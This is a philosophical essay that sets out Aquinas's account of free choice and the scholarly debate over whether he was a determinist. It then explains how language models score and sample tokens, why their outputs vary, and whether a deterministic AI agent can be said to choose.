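Theologians in Paris were arguing about these questions while Aquinas was teaching there. Rik van Nieuwenhove dates the first official reaction to 10 December 1270, when Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned thirteen propositions and excommunicated anyone who knowingly taught them. In the English translation collected in *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241*, the third proposition is that "the will of man wills or chooses from necessity", and the ninth is that free will is a passive power that appetite moves necessarily. The Latin of the ninth has *ab appetibili*, "by the desirable object", which brings it close to the problem of this section, because whatever looked good to Marta would necessarily move her will.

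Scholars usually date the sixth of the disputed questions on evil to about the same time, but disagree about whether Aquinas wrote it before or after Tempier acted. In it he says it is heretical to hold that people choose by necessity but without coercion. His position doesn't fit Tempier's list exactly, because the third proposition covers willing as well as choosing, and Aquinas held that everyone wills happiness by necessity. To reconcile the two, he would have had to read the proposition as referring to particular goods.

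He was more exposed on the ninth proposition because he did think that the desirable object moves the will. He answers that the will is, in words Kristinsson quotes, "an active principle which is not determined to one thing". He also says, in the question on evil, that even a sufficient cause doesn't always produce its effect by necessity, because something can prevent it. When the cause is a reason for willing something, the will itself can prevent the effect by removing that consideration or bringing in the opposite one. Marta has a sufficient reason to accept, but she can still put the salary out of her mind or think about Sundays.

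This shows what Aquinas wanted to hold. Many modern compatibilists would accept something like the opinion he calls heretical. A compatibilist interpreter can reply that he was attacking a cruder necessity, one that ignores deliberation. But if he had thought that some kinds of necessity leave free choice intact, he had good reason to say so here. Still, his critics thought he had sincerely rejected a thesis that followed from his other views.

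Tempier issued a much longer list in 1277, three years after Aquinas died. Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts sixteen propositions in it about the will and its freedom. One was that the will can't abstain from what reason dictates. Another was that the rational soul has the power to do otherwise only because reason can know opposites, which is close to Aquinas's claim that the whole root of freedom is in reason. Henry of Ghent was one of the theologians who advised Tempier. Scholars still dispute whether these advisers had Aquinas in mind.

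### The case that Aquinas rejects determinism

Some libertarian readers rely on the power to judge one's own judgment. MacDonald, an intellectualist, argues that Marta's choice can turn out differently because she can review her judgment and so judge differently. Hoffmann and Michon object that he mentions but doesn't solve the problem of why the review itself isn't necessitated. Gallagher holds that the will helps determine what the judgment contains, so he faces the regress. Henry, and later John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, went further and held that a person can finally judge one thing and choose another. Hoffmann and Michon think Aquinas can't accept this, because any reason Marta had for refusing would have led her to revise the judgment.

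Their own argument begins with how Aquinas deals with other threats to free choice. Suppose God, who can't be mistaken, has eternally believed that Marta will accept. She can't change what God believes, so it seems she can't avoid accepting. This argument has the same form as the one about her final judgment. Aquinas accepts the form but denies the conclusion. On his view, Marta's acceptance is future and open in itself but present to God, whose knowledge is outside time, and what is present can't fail to be so while it is present. He compares this with how a thing exists immaterially in the mind that understands it, which doesn't make the thing itself immaterial.

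Aquinas treats the other threats similarly. People in his time thought the stars governed events on earth. He answers that the stars can affect the senses but can't necessitate the intellect and will, which aren't material. He says passions may overwhelm reason, but otherwise they don't force anyone. Hoffmann and Michon observe that in each case he could have accepted the necessity and called it compatible with free choice, but he never does.

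They call this an argument from silence. Its weakness is that stars and divine beliefs are external to Marta, while her reasons are her own, so a compatibilist would expect Aquinas to treat the two differently. But he does discuss the inner threat at least once, in his commentary on Aristotle's *On Interpretation*. He reports that some people tried to deny contingency by claiming that the will can't turn away from what seems good, and he again denies the necessity, on the grounds that particular goods don't compel. Hoffmann and Michon admit that this doesn't fully answer the difficulty, because Marta's deliberation as a whole might still have been bound to end where it did.

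They turn to the defeasibility of practical reasoning to fill the gap, drawing on the twentieth-century philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A sound proof stays sound whatever one adds to it, but new considerations can overturn a practical conclusion even if none of the original beliefs were false. A man in Boston needs to get to New York quickly, and flying is the fastest way, so he concludes that he should fly. Then he remembers that he also wants to save money, and concludes that he should drive. Or he remembers that he wants to see more of his family, and stays at home.

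Aquinas's account of weakness of will contains something very similar. The weak man and the self-controlled man can both reason from two principles, that no one should commit fornication and that one should enjoy everything pleasurable. The self-controlled man reasons from the first and abstains, while the weak man reasons from the second and concludes that he should go ahead. On this view the weak man has a reason for what he does, even though he acts badly.

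Hoffmann and Michon allow that some reasoning compels its conclusion. If a surgeon asks only how to save a patient, and finds that a less invasive treatment makes amputation unnecessary, medical reasons settle the choice. She has what they call a contrastive reason, a reason for doing one thing rather than another. But an army doctor may leave the patient altogether because other soldiers need her more. No fixed list limits the ends a person may consider, and she may have no common scale on which to rank them. So she can finish deliberating with a good reason for each course and no reason that decides between them.

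Something must then end the deliberation. Hoffmann and Michon think the person herself gives one set of reasons more weight and settles on it. This can't result from further practical reasoning, or the regress would return, and they say it doesn't happen by chance either. They classify Aquinas as a believer in agent causation, the view that a person, as distinct from some event in her, can cause what she does.

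One can accept nearly all of this without becoming a libertarian. A doctor's provisional diagnosis is also defeasible, since a new test result may overturn it. But that doesn't show whether she could have reached a different diagnosis at the time from the evidence she had noticed. The claim that Marta can settle either way with everything else the same is what makes this reading libertarian. Hoffmann and Michon say that Aquinas never explicitly makes the point about weighting, and that they haven't ruled out a compatibilist reading.

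Critics will say that a choice is irrational without a contrastive reason, that is, a reason for choosing this rather than that. Defenders of I-II can fairly reply that Marta would have had a reason whichever way she chose, and that demanding a further, contrastive reason denies in advance that she could do either. But someone who asks why Marta settled on Bristol, when nothing in her thoughts or character up to then required it, may instead want to know what makes the settling something Marta did and not something that happened in her. "She did it, for a reason" answers that question only if one already accepts that agents can cause things in this way. The libertarian reading is the strongest available account of what Aquinas meant, but it is less secure as a demonstration that he avoided intellectual determinism.

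### Free acts without alternatives

Andrews calls Aquinas a compatibilist but denies that he was a determinist. Andrews separates two questions that people usually treat as one, whether free will requires alternatives and whether we have them. By "free will" he means the power to be responsible, in a general sense, for an act, as a painter is responsible for the skill in her pictures even if she is a bad person. He reserves "free choice" for acts that the person could have left undone under exactly the same conditions.

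On Andrews's reading, Aquinas holds that moral responsibility requires alternatives but free will doesn't, because people who will happiness, or who see God and can't turn away, still will of their own accord. Andrews's evidence is a discussion in *On Evil* of three people who do wrong under the influence of passion. The first could have resisted and didn't. The second has gone mad through a decline he had no power to stop. The third has got drunk and kills someone. Neither the madman nor the drunkard can help what he does at the time, but Aquinas blames the drunkard, and the only relevant difference is that he could have stopped earlier.

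Much of Andrews's disagreement with Hoffmann and Michon is about terms. Like Andrews, Hoffmann and Michon distinguish free will in a broad sense from free choice and trace the drunkard's blame to his earlier act. They call Aquinas a libertarian because they are asking about free choice, while Andrews, who is asking about free will, calls him a compatibilist. All three disagree in substance with Hause and Pasnau, who think that even our ordinary choices may be necessitated.

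Stump's case for responsibility without alternatives relies on passages where Aquinas says that a sudden movement of passion may escape free choice and still be a sin. Hoffmann and Michon reply that these passages concern a limit over time. Nobody can pay attention constantly, so everyone will slip eventually, but a person can avoid any one slip with effort. Their reading fits the same article, where Aquinas goes on to say that free choice can avoid any one of these movements if it makes an effort.

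### Is a mind that God moves an instrument?

Aquinas's view that no created thing acts unless God moves it raises a different kind of objection, which he presents in the first article of *Question Twenty-Four*. The objector argues that what is free is the cause of itself, but God turns people's minds wherever he wishes. The objector rejects the reply that God is only a remote cause and the mind the principal one, because a first cause influences an effect more than a second cause does. The objector adds that anything that moves other things only because something else moves it is an instrument, and an instrument isn't free because it acts only as someone uses it.

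Aquinas replies that "instrument" has two senses. In the proper sense, an instrument receives no source of motion of its own from its mover, as when a carpenter moves a saw, and it has no freedom. In a looser sense, an instrument is anything that moves something else while being moved itself, even if it has its own source of motion. The human mind is an instrument only in the looser sense, because it can be moved by another and still move itself.

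By Aquinas's own account, an internal source of motion isn't enough for freedom, since a falling stone has one too. The reply removes an objection to freedom, but the positive case still rests on the power to judge one's own judgment. Aquinas holds that God is the principal cause without qualification, but that the second cause is principal in one respect, because the effect resembles it more closely. He uses the same distinction between principal cause and instrument when he asks to whom an effect belongs.

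Aquinas goes further in *Of Free-will*, question 83 of the *Summa*'s first part, and says that what is free need not be the first cause of itself. God moves each thing according to its nature, so when he moves people, he doesn't make their acts less voluntary but causes them to be voluntary. Hoffmann and Michon illustrate this with burning wood. God is the first cause of the burning, but the fire is what burns the wood. Similarly, Marta makes her own choice, and God doesn't make it in her place.

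The harder question is whether Marta could choose anything other than what God wills. Aquinas says God's will never fails and settles how things happen as well as what happens. God therefore arranges necessary causes for some effects and contingent causes, including human choice, for others. Aquinas's example is a person whom God wants to save. This is consistent with the person being able to be damned, because their will can still fail, but not with their actually being damned. Hoffmann and Michon concede that Aquinas never explains how Marta can contingently will something that God's will makes certain. They insist only that he doesn't solve the problem by calling necessity compatible with free choice.

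Dominicans and Jesuits fought over this from the 1580s. The Dominican Domingo Báñez taught that God moves the will beforehand to the particular act it performs, and that the act infallibly follows. He held that the person keeps the power to do otherwise, although she can't receive God's motion and also do the opposite. Jesuits thought this left no freedom. Luis de Molina, the best known of them, proposed that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and governs the world by choosing which situations to bring about. Dominicans objected that this made God's plans depend on creatures. Pope Clement VIII set up a commission on the dispute, and in 1607 Paul V ended the hearings without a decision and forbade each side to condemn the other.

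Even Báñez's position gives little support to the view that Aquinas accepts ordinary determinism. It depends on God being a unique kind of cause, who can make an act both certain and free because he gives the agent her nature and her power to act. Created causes such as the stars, upbringing and brain chemistry can't do that. Hoffmann and Michon say that if any created cause other than Marta produced her choice, she would no longer be its proper source.

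### What a deterministic agent would need

On Hause's reading, an agent could choose freely even if its every judgment and choice followed necessarily from its past. It would need an intellect that grasps what is good as such, deliberates about means and reaches a final judgment, and a will that chooses on the basis of that judgment. Such an agent would have chosen otherwise if it had judged otherwise.

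Pasnau's reading also requires the agent to have long-term goals and higher desires, and to be able to hold back an immediate judgment or impulse that conflicts with them. A creature that always followed its strongest present impression would fail this test for the same reason as the sheep. Where the goals came from doesn't matter, as long as they govern what the agent does.

For Andrews, whether a deterministic agent could be responsible depends on the kind of responsibility. An agent with its own uncoerced will could, like people who will happiness, will freely and deserve credit for what it did well. But it couldn't have free choice, so it couldn't earn moral praise or blame.

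Stump would not require alternatives for moral responsibility, but would still require that the act originate in the agent. A deterministic agent would fail that requirement too if the causes of its choices lay outside it, as they would if they went back to before the agent existed.

On Hoffmann and Michon's reading, and on MacDonald's, such an agent has no free choice. It might compare options, revise its conclusions when new considerations arrived, and review its own judgments, but each review would still have only one possible result. Nor could it be responsible because of an earlier choice, as the drunkard is, because it could not have done anything else then either.

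## What is fixed and what is random when a language model produces an output?

How a language model produces its outputs partly determines whether any reading of Aquinas's conditions for choice could apply to it. Most of the process is fixed arithmetic. Chance usually enters at a single step, and even there the "random" numbers normally come from a formula.

Suppose the hospital in Bristol uses a language model to answer emails from applicants. Marta has written to ask for another week to decide. The model has begun its reply with "We", and the next word could be "can", "may" or "cannot".

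### From the email to the scores

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and scores the words that could come next. It uses a great many numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training so that the words that ought to come next get higher scores. After training, the weights normally stay the same for everyone who uses that version of the model, whatever text they enter.

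The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. To produce the next token, the model takes as input all the tokens before it, here the hospital's instructions, Marta's email and the word "We".

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a model scores each token in its vocabulary. The model turns the input into a list of numbers that reflects all the earlier tokens, some more than others. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, which training has fixed. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a small constant for that token. In their toy example, the input's list is 1.0 and 0.5, the list for a token that looks up a customer's order is 2.0 and 1.0, and the constant is zero. The token's score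 is (1.0 × 2.0) + (0.5 × 1.0) = 2.5. The same token can score high after one text and low after another because the input's list changes.

If the weights, the input and the arithmetic are the same, the scores are the same. Some training methods add randomness, for example by switching off parts of the network, but programs normally disable this when people use the model. Hydari and Iqbal warn against imagining that the network tries out random lines of thought. A standard network performs the same operations in the same order every time.

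### From the scores to a token

Let "can" score 2, "may" 1 and "cannot" 0, and ignore all the other tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\exp(x)$ is $e$, about 2.718, raised to the power $x$. $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the person running the program can set. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "can" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or about 0.67.

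| Temperature | "can" (score 2) | "may" (score 1) | "cannot" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature favours the leading token, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. The order never changes. (Two of the rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The program now needs a rule for getting from probabilities to a single token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so Marta's reply continues with "can" every time. A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so programs that offer this setting usually use greedy decoding instead.

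Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. The program can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, then pick a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, numbers up to 0.67 give "can", numbers from there to 0.91 give "may", and the rest give "cannot". If the number is 0.95, the output is "cannot" and the hospital turns Marta down. At temperature 0.5 the same number gives "may", because temperature changes the lengths of the stretches.

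Many programs discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level. With a level of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it keeps "can" and "may", which together have 0.91, and drops "cannot", so a refusal is impossible at this point even though the model gave it a score. The program then rescales the probabilities of "can" and "may" to about 0.73 and 0.27.

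The program adds each token it takes to the input and runs the whole calculation again. Each token therefore affects the scores of all the later ones, and a reply that begins "We cannot" will probably go on to apologize. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of twenty tokens.

### Where the random numbers come from

Computers usually sample with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that produces numbers that look random. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. If the seed, the weights, the input, the settings and the way the computer does its arithmetic are all the same, sampling has only one possible result.

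So both descriptions of Marta's reply are correct. Before anyone sets the seed, the best forecast gives "cannot" a probability of 0.09. Once the seed is set, the reply is as fixed as a sum on a calculator. Hydari and Iqbal compare this with a computer simulation, which people describe with probabilities even though anyone with the seed can repeat a run exactly. A program could instead take its random numbers from a physical process such as electrical noise, and then no seed would reproduce them.

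It is possible but difficult to fix everything that affects a model's output. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system designed to give repeatable outputs. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, all the tokens and scores matched exactly. Between two different types of chip, the scores differed by about 0.0000001. Commercial services offer weaker guarantees. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Advanced usage*, explains how to set a seed to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

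### Adding noise and taking the highest score

Another way to sample, the Gumbel-max method, looks much more like greedy decoding. For each token, the program draws a separate random number $u$ between 0 and 1, converts it into noise with the formula $-\ln(-\ln u)$, and adds the noise to the token's score. It then takes the token with the highest total. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) traces the method to work that Gumbel published in 1954.

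Suppose the temperature is 1 and the program draws 0.3 for "can", 0.8 for "may" and 0.5 for "cannot". The noise values are then about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are 1.81 for "can", 2.50 for "may" and 0.37 for "cannot", so the program takes "may". Over many draws, it takes "can" 67% of the time, "may" 24% and "cannot" 9%. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes a proof that the method reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly.

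For other temperatures, the program can multiply the noise by the temperature before adding it. At 0.5 the totals become 1.91 for "can" and 1.75 for "may", so the program picks "can" with the same draws. At 0 there is no noise, so the program picks the word with the highest score, which is greedy decoding.

The method separates the model's contribution from that of chance. The program could draw all the noise before Marta writes her email, store it, and then compute the reply without further randomness. It could also use the same noise with a different email. If Marta had asked for only one extra day, "can" might have scored 3 instead of 2. With the original noise and a temperature of 1, the total for "can" would then be 2.81, higher than the total for "may". *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this technique to student writing by recording the noise behind a text, changing the model's input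 and replaying the noise.

Auditors can also use stored noise. In *DiFR* (2025), the auditor shares a seed with the company running the model, so the auditor can work out which token the model should have produced and measure how far the company's token is from it.

### Why the same settings can give different texts

A model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same question, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers. Anthropic warns in *Method*, a reference page for programmers, that even at temperature 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic".

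*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that a large model, asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions, and doing them in a different order can slightly change the scores it gives possible next tokens.

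Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changes of order to parts of the chip that work side by side and don't always finish in the same sequence. Thinking Machines Lab argues that when people use a model, the cause is instead the size of the batch in which a company processes their requests, which affects how the chip divides up its additions. The reply to Marta could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size made no difference, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. In a separate test, the change increased the time needed to produce 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42, even after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and announces a deterministic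 mode for SGLang, a program for running language models.

Later measurements in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) also fit the lab's explanation. They ran the same texts through a small model twice, one text at a time, and the top token never changed. When they processed the texts in batches of 32, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At each of those steps, the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. "Can" leads "may" by a whole point, so a disturbance that small would not have changed Marta's reply. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also stress that the disturbance isn't random, since a batch of a given shape always produces the same one.

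Near-ties do occur in ordinary text, though. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding selected "have" instead of "know", and the answers diverged from there.

Even if a change at any one step is rare, many long answers can end up different, because they have many steps and one change can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the least precise of three number formats, more than 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged in at least one combination, compared with 2.2% with the most precise format. They found that rounding also adds variation when programs sample.

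The software matters as well as the batch. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) replaced the program that computes attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, with another that performs the same mathematical operation. At temperature 0, this changed between 39% and 55% of the answers, depending on the model, while repeated runs with the same software differed in under 1% of cases. For the model that changed most, 90.2% of answers were correct with one program and 92.6% with the other, so most of the answers that differed in wording must still have been correct. In one of Verma's batching tests, a different batch changed a model's answer from the 58th token on, but this did not happen again in five repeats of the test.

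### From tokens to actions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model repeatedly to carry out a task and can affect things outside the conversation. Hydari and Iqbal describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model scores the possible next tokens, and the program takes one, adds it to the input and repeats. In the outer loop, the program reads the finished text as an instruction, carries it out, adds the result to the input and calls the model again.

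Suppose the hospital's program can read the staff rota, send email and forward messages to a manager. The program combines its instructions, Marta's email and a description of these tools into an input for the model. The model may first produce some reasoning, for example that Marta wants a week and that the ward might be short of nurses. It then produces a request for next month's rota in a set format. Ordinary software recognizes the format, fetches the rota and adds it to the input. In the next round the model produces an email to Marta, and the software sends it.

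The program picks the tokens of its reasoning one at a time, by the same rule it uses for the email. If it samples, a different token early in the reasoning might lead it to forward Marta's request to a manager without looking at the rota. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a few tokens make the difference between looking up a customer's order and passing the dispute to a member of staff.

Some of the variation between an agent's runs comes from changes in the data it receives rather than from token sampling. If a nurse resigns between two runs, the same request for the rota may return a different answer even with the same seed. To repeat a run exactly, one would have to record everything the agent received from outside and play it back.

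### Where one might look for a choice

One might look for a choice in Marta's case at the level of the token, the sentence, the plan or the action.

The alternatives are explicit at each token, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary and the program takes one. But many tokens are commas or fragments of words, and taking "can" determines very little about what the output says until the model generates the rest of the sentence.

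Ordinary decoding never compares whole sentences, so even greedy decoding can miss the most probable one. Suppose the first word has a 0.67 probability of being "can" and a 0.24 probability of being "may". Given the first word, the likeliest sentence beginning with "can" has a probability of 0.3, and the likeliest one beginning with "may" has a probability of 0.95. The overall probabilities are then 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.20, for the "can" sentence and 0.24 × 0.95, or about 0.23, for the "may" sentence. Greedy decoding still starts with "can" because it is the more probable first word. Some systems compare complete answers by generating several and using another program to rank them.

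A plan appears as text in the model's reasoning. The text may list several options, such as granting the week, refusing it or asking a manager, with points for and against each. It becomes part of the input, so it affects what the model produces next, but later tokens can still contradict or replace the plan.

The action is the email that reaches Marta, or the forwarded message. It depends on both the model's text and the software that interprets the text and carries it out. If the hospital required a manager to approve every refusal, the model could produce a complete email turning Marta down, and the software would hold it back.

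## Does deterministic computation rule out choice?

Suppose the hospital in Bristol runs its program with greedy decoding, on software that gives repeatable results. Marta's email arrives, and the program grants her the extra week. Anyone who restored the same files and sent the same email would get exactly the same reply.

Many people would conclude that the program didn't choose its reply, and they have a good argument. The weights, the input and the algorithm together fix the output. The program controls none of them, since training set the weights, the hospital and Marta wrote the input, and engineers wrote the algorithm. An agent doesn't seem to control an outcome if it controls none of the facts that fix it. For Aquinas, to choose is to take one thing and refuse another, and an agent can't refuse something it was never able to take. The consequence argument is the same reasoning about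 human beings, with the distant past and the laws of nature in place of the weights and the input.

The argument is stronger for programs than for people. Nobody can repeat Marta's Thursday night to see whether she always accepts the job, but engineers can rerun a program as often as they like, so the claim that its state fixes its output doesn't depend on a disputed theory about the universe.

Each token a program produces becomes input for the next, so the program might seem to control part of its input. But the first token depends only on things the program didn't produce, the second depends on those things and the first token, and so on to the end of the reply. The same holds for a model that helps adjust its own weights, since it starts with weights it didn't adjust.

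In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, Kirby and Danks (2024) discuss a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian. They call such systems "essentially deterministic" but still apply the medieval division between intellect and will to them. On a rainy day, a man's intellect tells him to take an umbrella, and his will picks the red one instead of the blue. In the taxi, the designers supply the "intellect", and the "will" selects the response when the taxi meets something nobody planned for, such as an oddly painted crosswalk. But this "will" is only whatever the designers left unspecified. The camera image and the software still determine what the taxi does at the crosswalk, even though nobody foresaw it.

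The argument needs both of its main premises. Marta didn't choose her genes, her upbringing or the arrival of the letter, and if lacking control over one's starting point ruled out choice, nobody would ever choose anything. A libertarian says Marta differs from the program because her starting point doesn't fix what she does.

### What "determined to one" means

In the *Summa*'s question on choice, Aquinas says that choice has no place in things altogether determined to one. The hospital's program seems an obvious case, but "determined to one" can be taken in two ways. It may mean that a thing's exact state at a given moment allows only one outcome (the state sense), or that a thing's nature gives it one kind of response, as fire heats what is near it and never cools it (the nature sense).

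Aquinas's examples support the nature sense. He cites how all swallows build their nests and what sheep do when they see wolves, which are facts about kinds of animal. He also says that the will is determined to one thing in general, the good, but not to any particular good. This is hard to make sense of if "determined to one thing" is about exact states, because an exact state either fixes a particular outcome or fixes nothing.

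In the last article of New Advent's *Question 115. The action of the corporeal creature*, Aquinas denies that bodily causes always produce their effects by necessity, because other things can get in the way. In his example, a burning body falls from the upper air and sets fire to something on the ground. One heavenly cause may explain why the body caught fire and fell, and another may explain why there was fuel on the ground. But he thinks no heavenly cause explains why the body landed on the fuel, because that was a coincidence. He doesn't conclude, as a modern determinist would, that the two histories together made the fire inevitable. On his view, fire can be determined to one by nature even though not all its effects are inevitable.

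In the state sense, the hospital's program is determined to one, and rerunning it would show this. But if physics is deterministic and Marta is wholly physical, she is also determined to one in that sense.

In the nature sense, the answer is less clear. The same model can grant one applicant a week, refuse another, and write equally fluent cases for Bristol and for Leeds, so it does not resemble the swallows. Still, a sheep also does different things in different situations, such as fleeing wolves, eating grass and following the flock. Aquinas denies it free choice because nature supplies its one judgment in each situation. Someone could say that the weights supply the program's judgments in the same way, only for vastly more situations. To settle this, we would have to know how the program reaches its answer in a single situation, and in particular whether it compares options.

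The fact that a program's state fixes its output doesn't by itself show that the program is determined to one in Aquinas's usual sense. That would follow only if a free judgment must be able to go either way while everything else stays the same. Libertarian readers think Aquinas held this, and compatibilist readers think he didn't.

### The influence of the stars

Aquinas faced a theory quite close to physical determinism, the belief that the stars govern events on earth. Astrologers relied on it to forecast what people would do. The Dominican philosopher Anselm Ramelow thinks the theory deserves more respect than it usually gets. In *Delimiting Freedom* (2023), he points out that the stars move with mathematical regularity, as things that obey laws of nature do, and that astrology was the best science available at the time. Laws of nature are now taken to govern our own bodies and brains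 too, where they influence our appetites much as the stars were supposed to.

In the fourth article of Question 115, Aquinas accepts that heavenly bodies act directly on other bodies, and so can affect any power of the soul that works through a bodily organ, as sight works through the eye. If the intellect and the will were powers of this kind, he says, the heavenly bodies would necessarily cause human choices, and people would act by natural instinct, as animals do. But he holds that the intellect and the will have no organs, so the stars can affect them only indirectly. The intellect depends on imagination and memory, so a fever that disturbs these may make Marta think badly about Bristol. The body affects the will less, because the passions it stirs up only incline the will, as Marta's timidity does.

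In CCEL's *Whether the will is moved by a heavenly body?*, an article from the *Summa*, Aquinas accepts that astrologers' forecasts about human behaviour are right in most cases, because most people follow their passions and only the wise resist them. So he doesn't object to predicting what free people will do. Ramelow describes how later Jesuits dealt with the same problem. Suppose that one in every thousand inhabitants of Madrid commits a mortal sin each day. Even if nobody has done so by a minute to midnight, nobody is forced to sin before midnight.

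All of this rests on the claim that the intellect and the will have no organ. Ramelow argues that the intellect can think about being in general and the will can want the good in general, whereas anything in a material organ has to be particular. He also argues that the mind can turn back on itself as a whole, which no body can do, just as a briefcase can't contain itself. A system with feedback can have one part that adjusts another, or return to its own state at a later moment, but it can't turn back on the whole of itself at once.

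Neither argument supports free choice in a computer, or is meant to. Every step in the hospital's program is an operation of some physical part, so the program meets Aquinas's condition, and he would have to conclude that bodily causes produce its replies. But it isn't clear that people turn back on themselves in the way Ramelow describes. When Marta examines on Tuesday the judgment she made on Monday, she too returns to an earlier state at a later moment.

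Ramelow also cites evidence from surgery. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could raise a patient's arm by stimulating the brain, and the patient would say "you did that, not I". He could call up memories this way but not beliefs. Ramelow takes this to show that the brain isn't the organ of thought or will. The evidence is weak, because a belief might depend on activity across much of the brain, which an electrode in one place could hardly reproduce. Ramelow himself stresses that even a simple notion like that of a hammer is scattered over many regions.

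Many readers will reject the premise and say that people think and want with their brains. Aquinas's argument then can't separate Marta from the program, because it implies that she isn't free either. Ramelow agrees that if the brain were the organ of thought and will, we would not be free. Readers who disagree with him have two main replies. They can deny that a power with a physical organ must be unfree, but then being physical doesn't count against the program either. Or they can say that brains, unlike deterministic programs, leave some outcomes open. In that case, the difference between Marta and the program is a matter of physics and engineering, and a source of physical noise in the computer might remove it.

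Keeping the premise also raises a problem. If an immaterial will moves Marta's hand when she signs the contract, then something happens in her body that physical causes don't fully explain. Ramelow accepts this too, and suggests that some laws of nature may hold without exception only in inorganic matter, where scientists usually test them.

Ramelow has another argument against determinism. If brain physiology determined what a scientist concluded, he says, the scientist would be tracking physical causes and not reasons, and could never know whether the conclusion was sound. This is hard to accept, because physical causes determine every step of a program that checks mathematical proofs, yet the program accepts a proof only if it is valid. Ramelow could answer that the reasoning belongs to the programmers, just as Aquinas said the order in a clock's movement comes from the clockmaker. That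 may be right about the program, but he would still be conceding that a chain of physical causes can reliably follow the rules of logic. Physical causation alone therefore doesn't show that the scientist isn't tracking reasons.

### List's argument that a fixed program can have options

The philosopher Christian List denies that deterministic algorithms exclude free will, even though he thinks free will requires alternatives. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he says a free agent must meet three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action it could take. And it must have causal control, meaning that its own intentional states make the difference to what it does.

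List borrows his method from Daniel Dennett, who held that anything is an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires as evidence of agency, not as its definition. We believe in gravity because it explains so much, and he thinks we can believe in agents for the same reason.

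List understands beliefs and desires in a minimal sense. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Critics object that language models give inconsistent answers to different users and only match text to text. List replies that an accurate picture of the world might help a system predict text, so it may have developed one. He cites researchers who found units inside language models that track places and dates. He agrees that whether a given system has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

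List's argument about alternatives starts from what it takes to explain an action. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter faced several parties, evaluated them somehow and picked one on that basis. The explanation makes no sense if the voter had nothing to pick from. If we explain a program's behaviour in this way, we have to assume that it has options too. We also tend to ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping, which presupposes that both were options.

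That still leaves the objection that the algorithm allows only one output. List answers by distinguishing levels of description. At the micro-level, a computer's state consists of vast numbers of binary operations, and at the macro-level it consists of things like goals and representations. Many different micro-states can realize the same macro-state. An option is possible at a given level if it is compatible with the computer's state at that level.

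Suppose the hospital's program aims to treat applicants well and keep the wards staffed, and has just read Marta's request. This is its macro-state. Suppose also that "can" and "cannot" nearly tie for the next word, so that rounding produces "can" in a batch of 8 and "cannot" in a batch of 32. Only one reply is possible given the program's exact state, which includes the batch size, but both are possible given its macro-state, which doesn't. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at a higher one, and that free will requires openness only at the level of agency.

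An intention causally controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it, and would have acted in the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances. When a committee member votes by raising his arm, his intention to vote "yes" meets both conditions. The exact firing pattern of his neurons fails the first, because he would have raised his arm even if a few neurons had fired differently. On this view, a program has control if changes in its goals and representations account for changes in its behaviour better than the details of its algorithm do.

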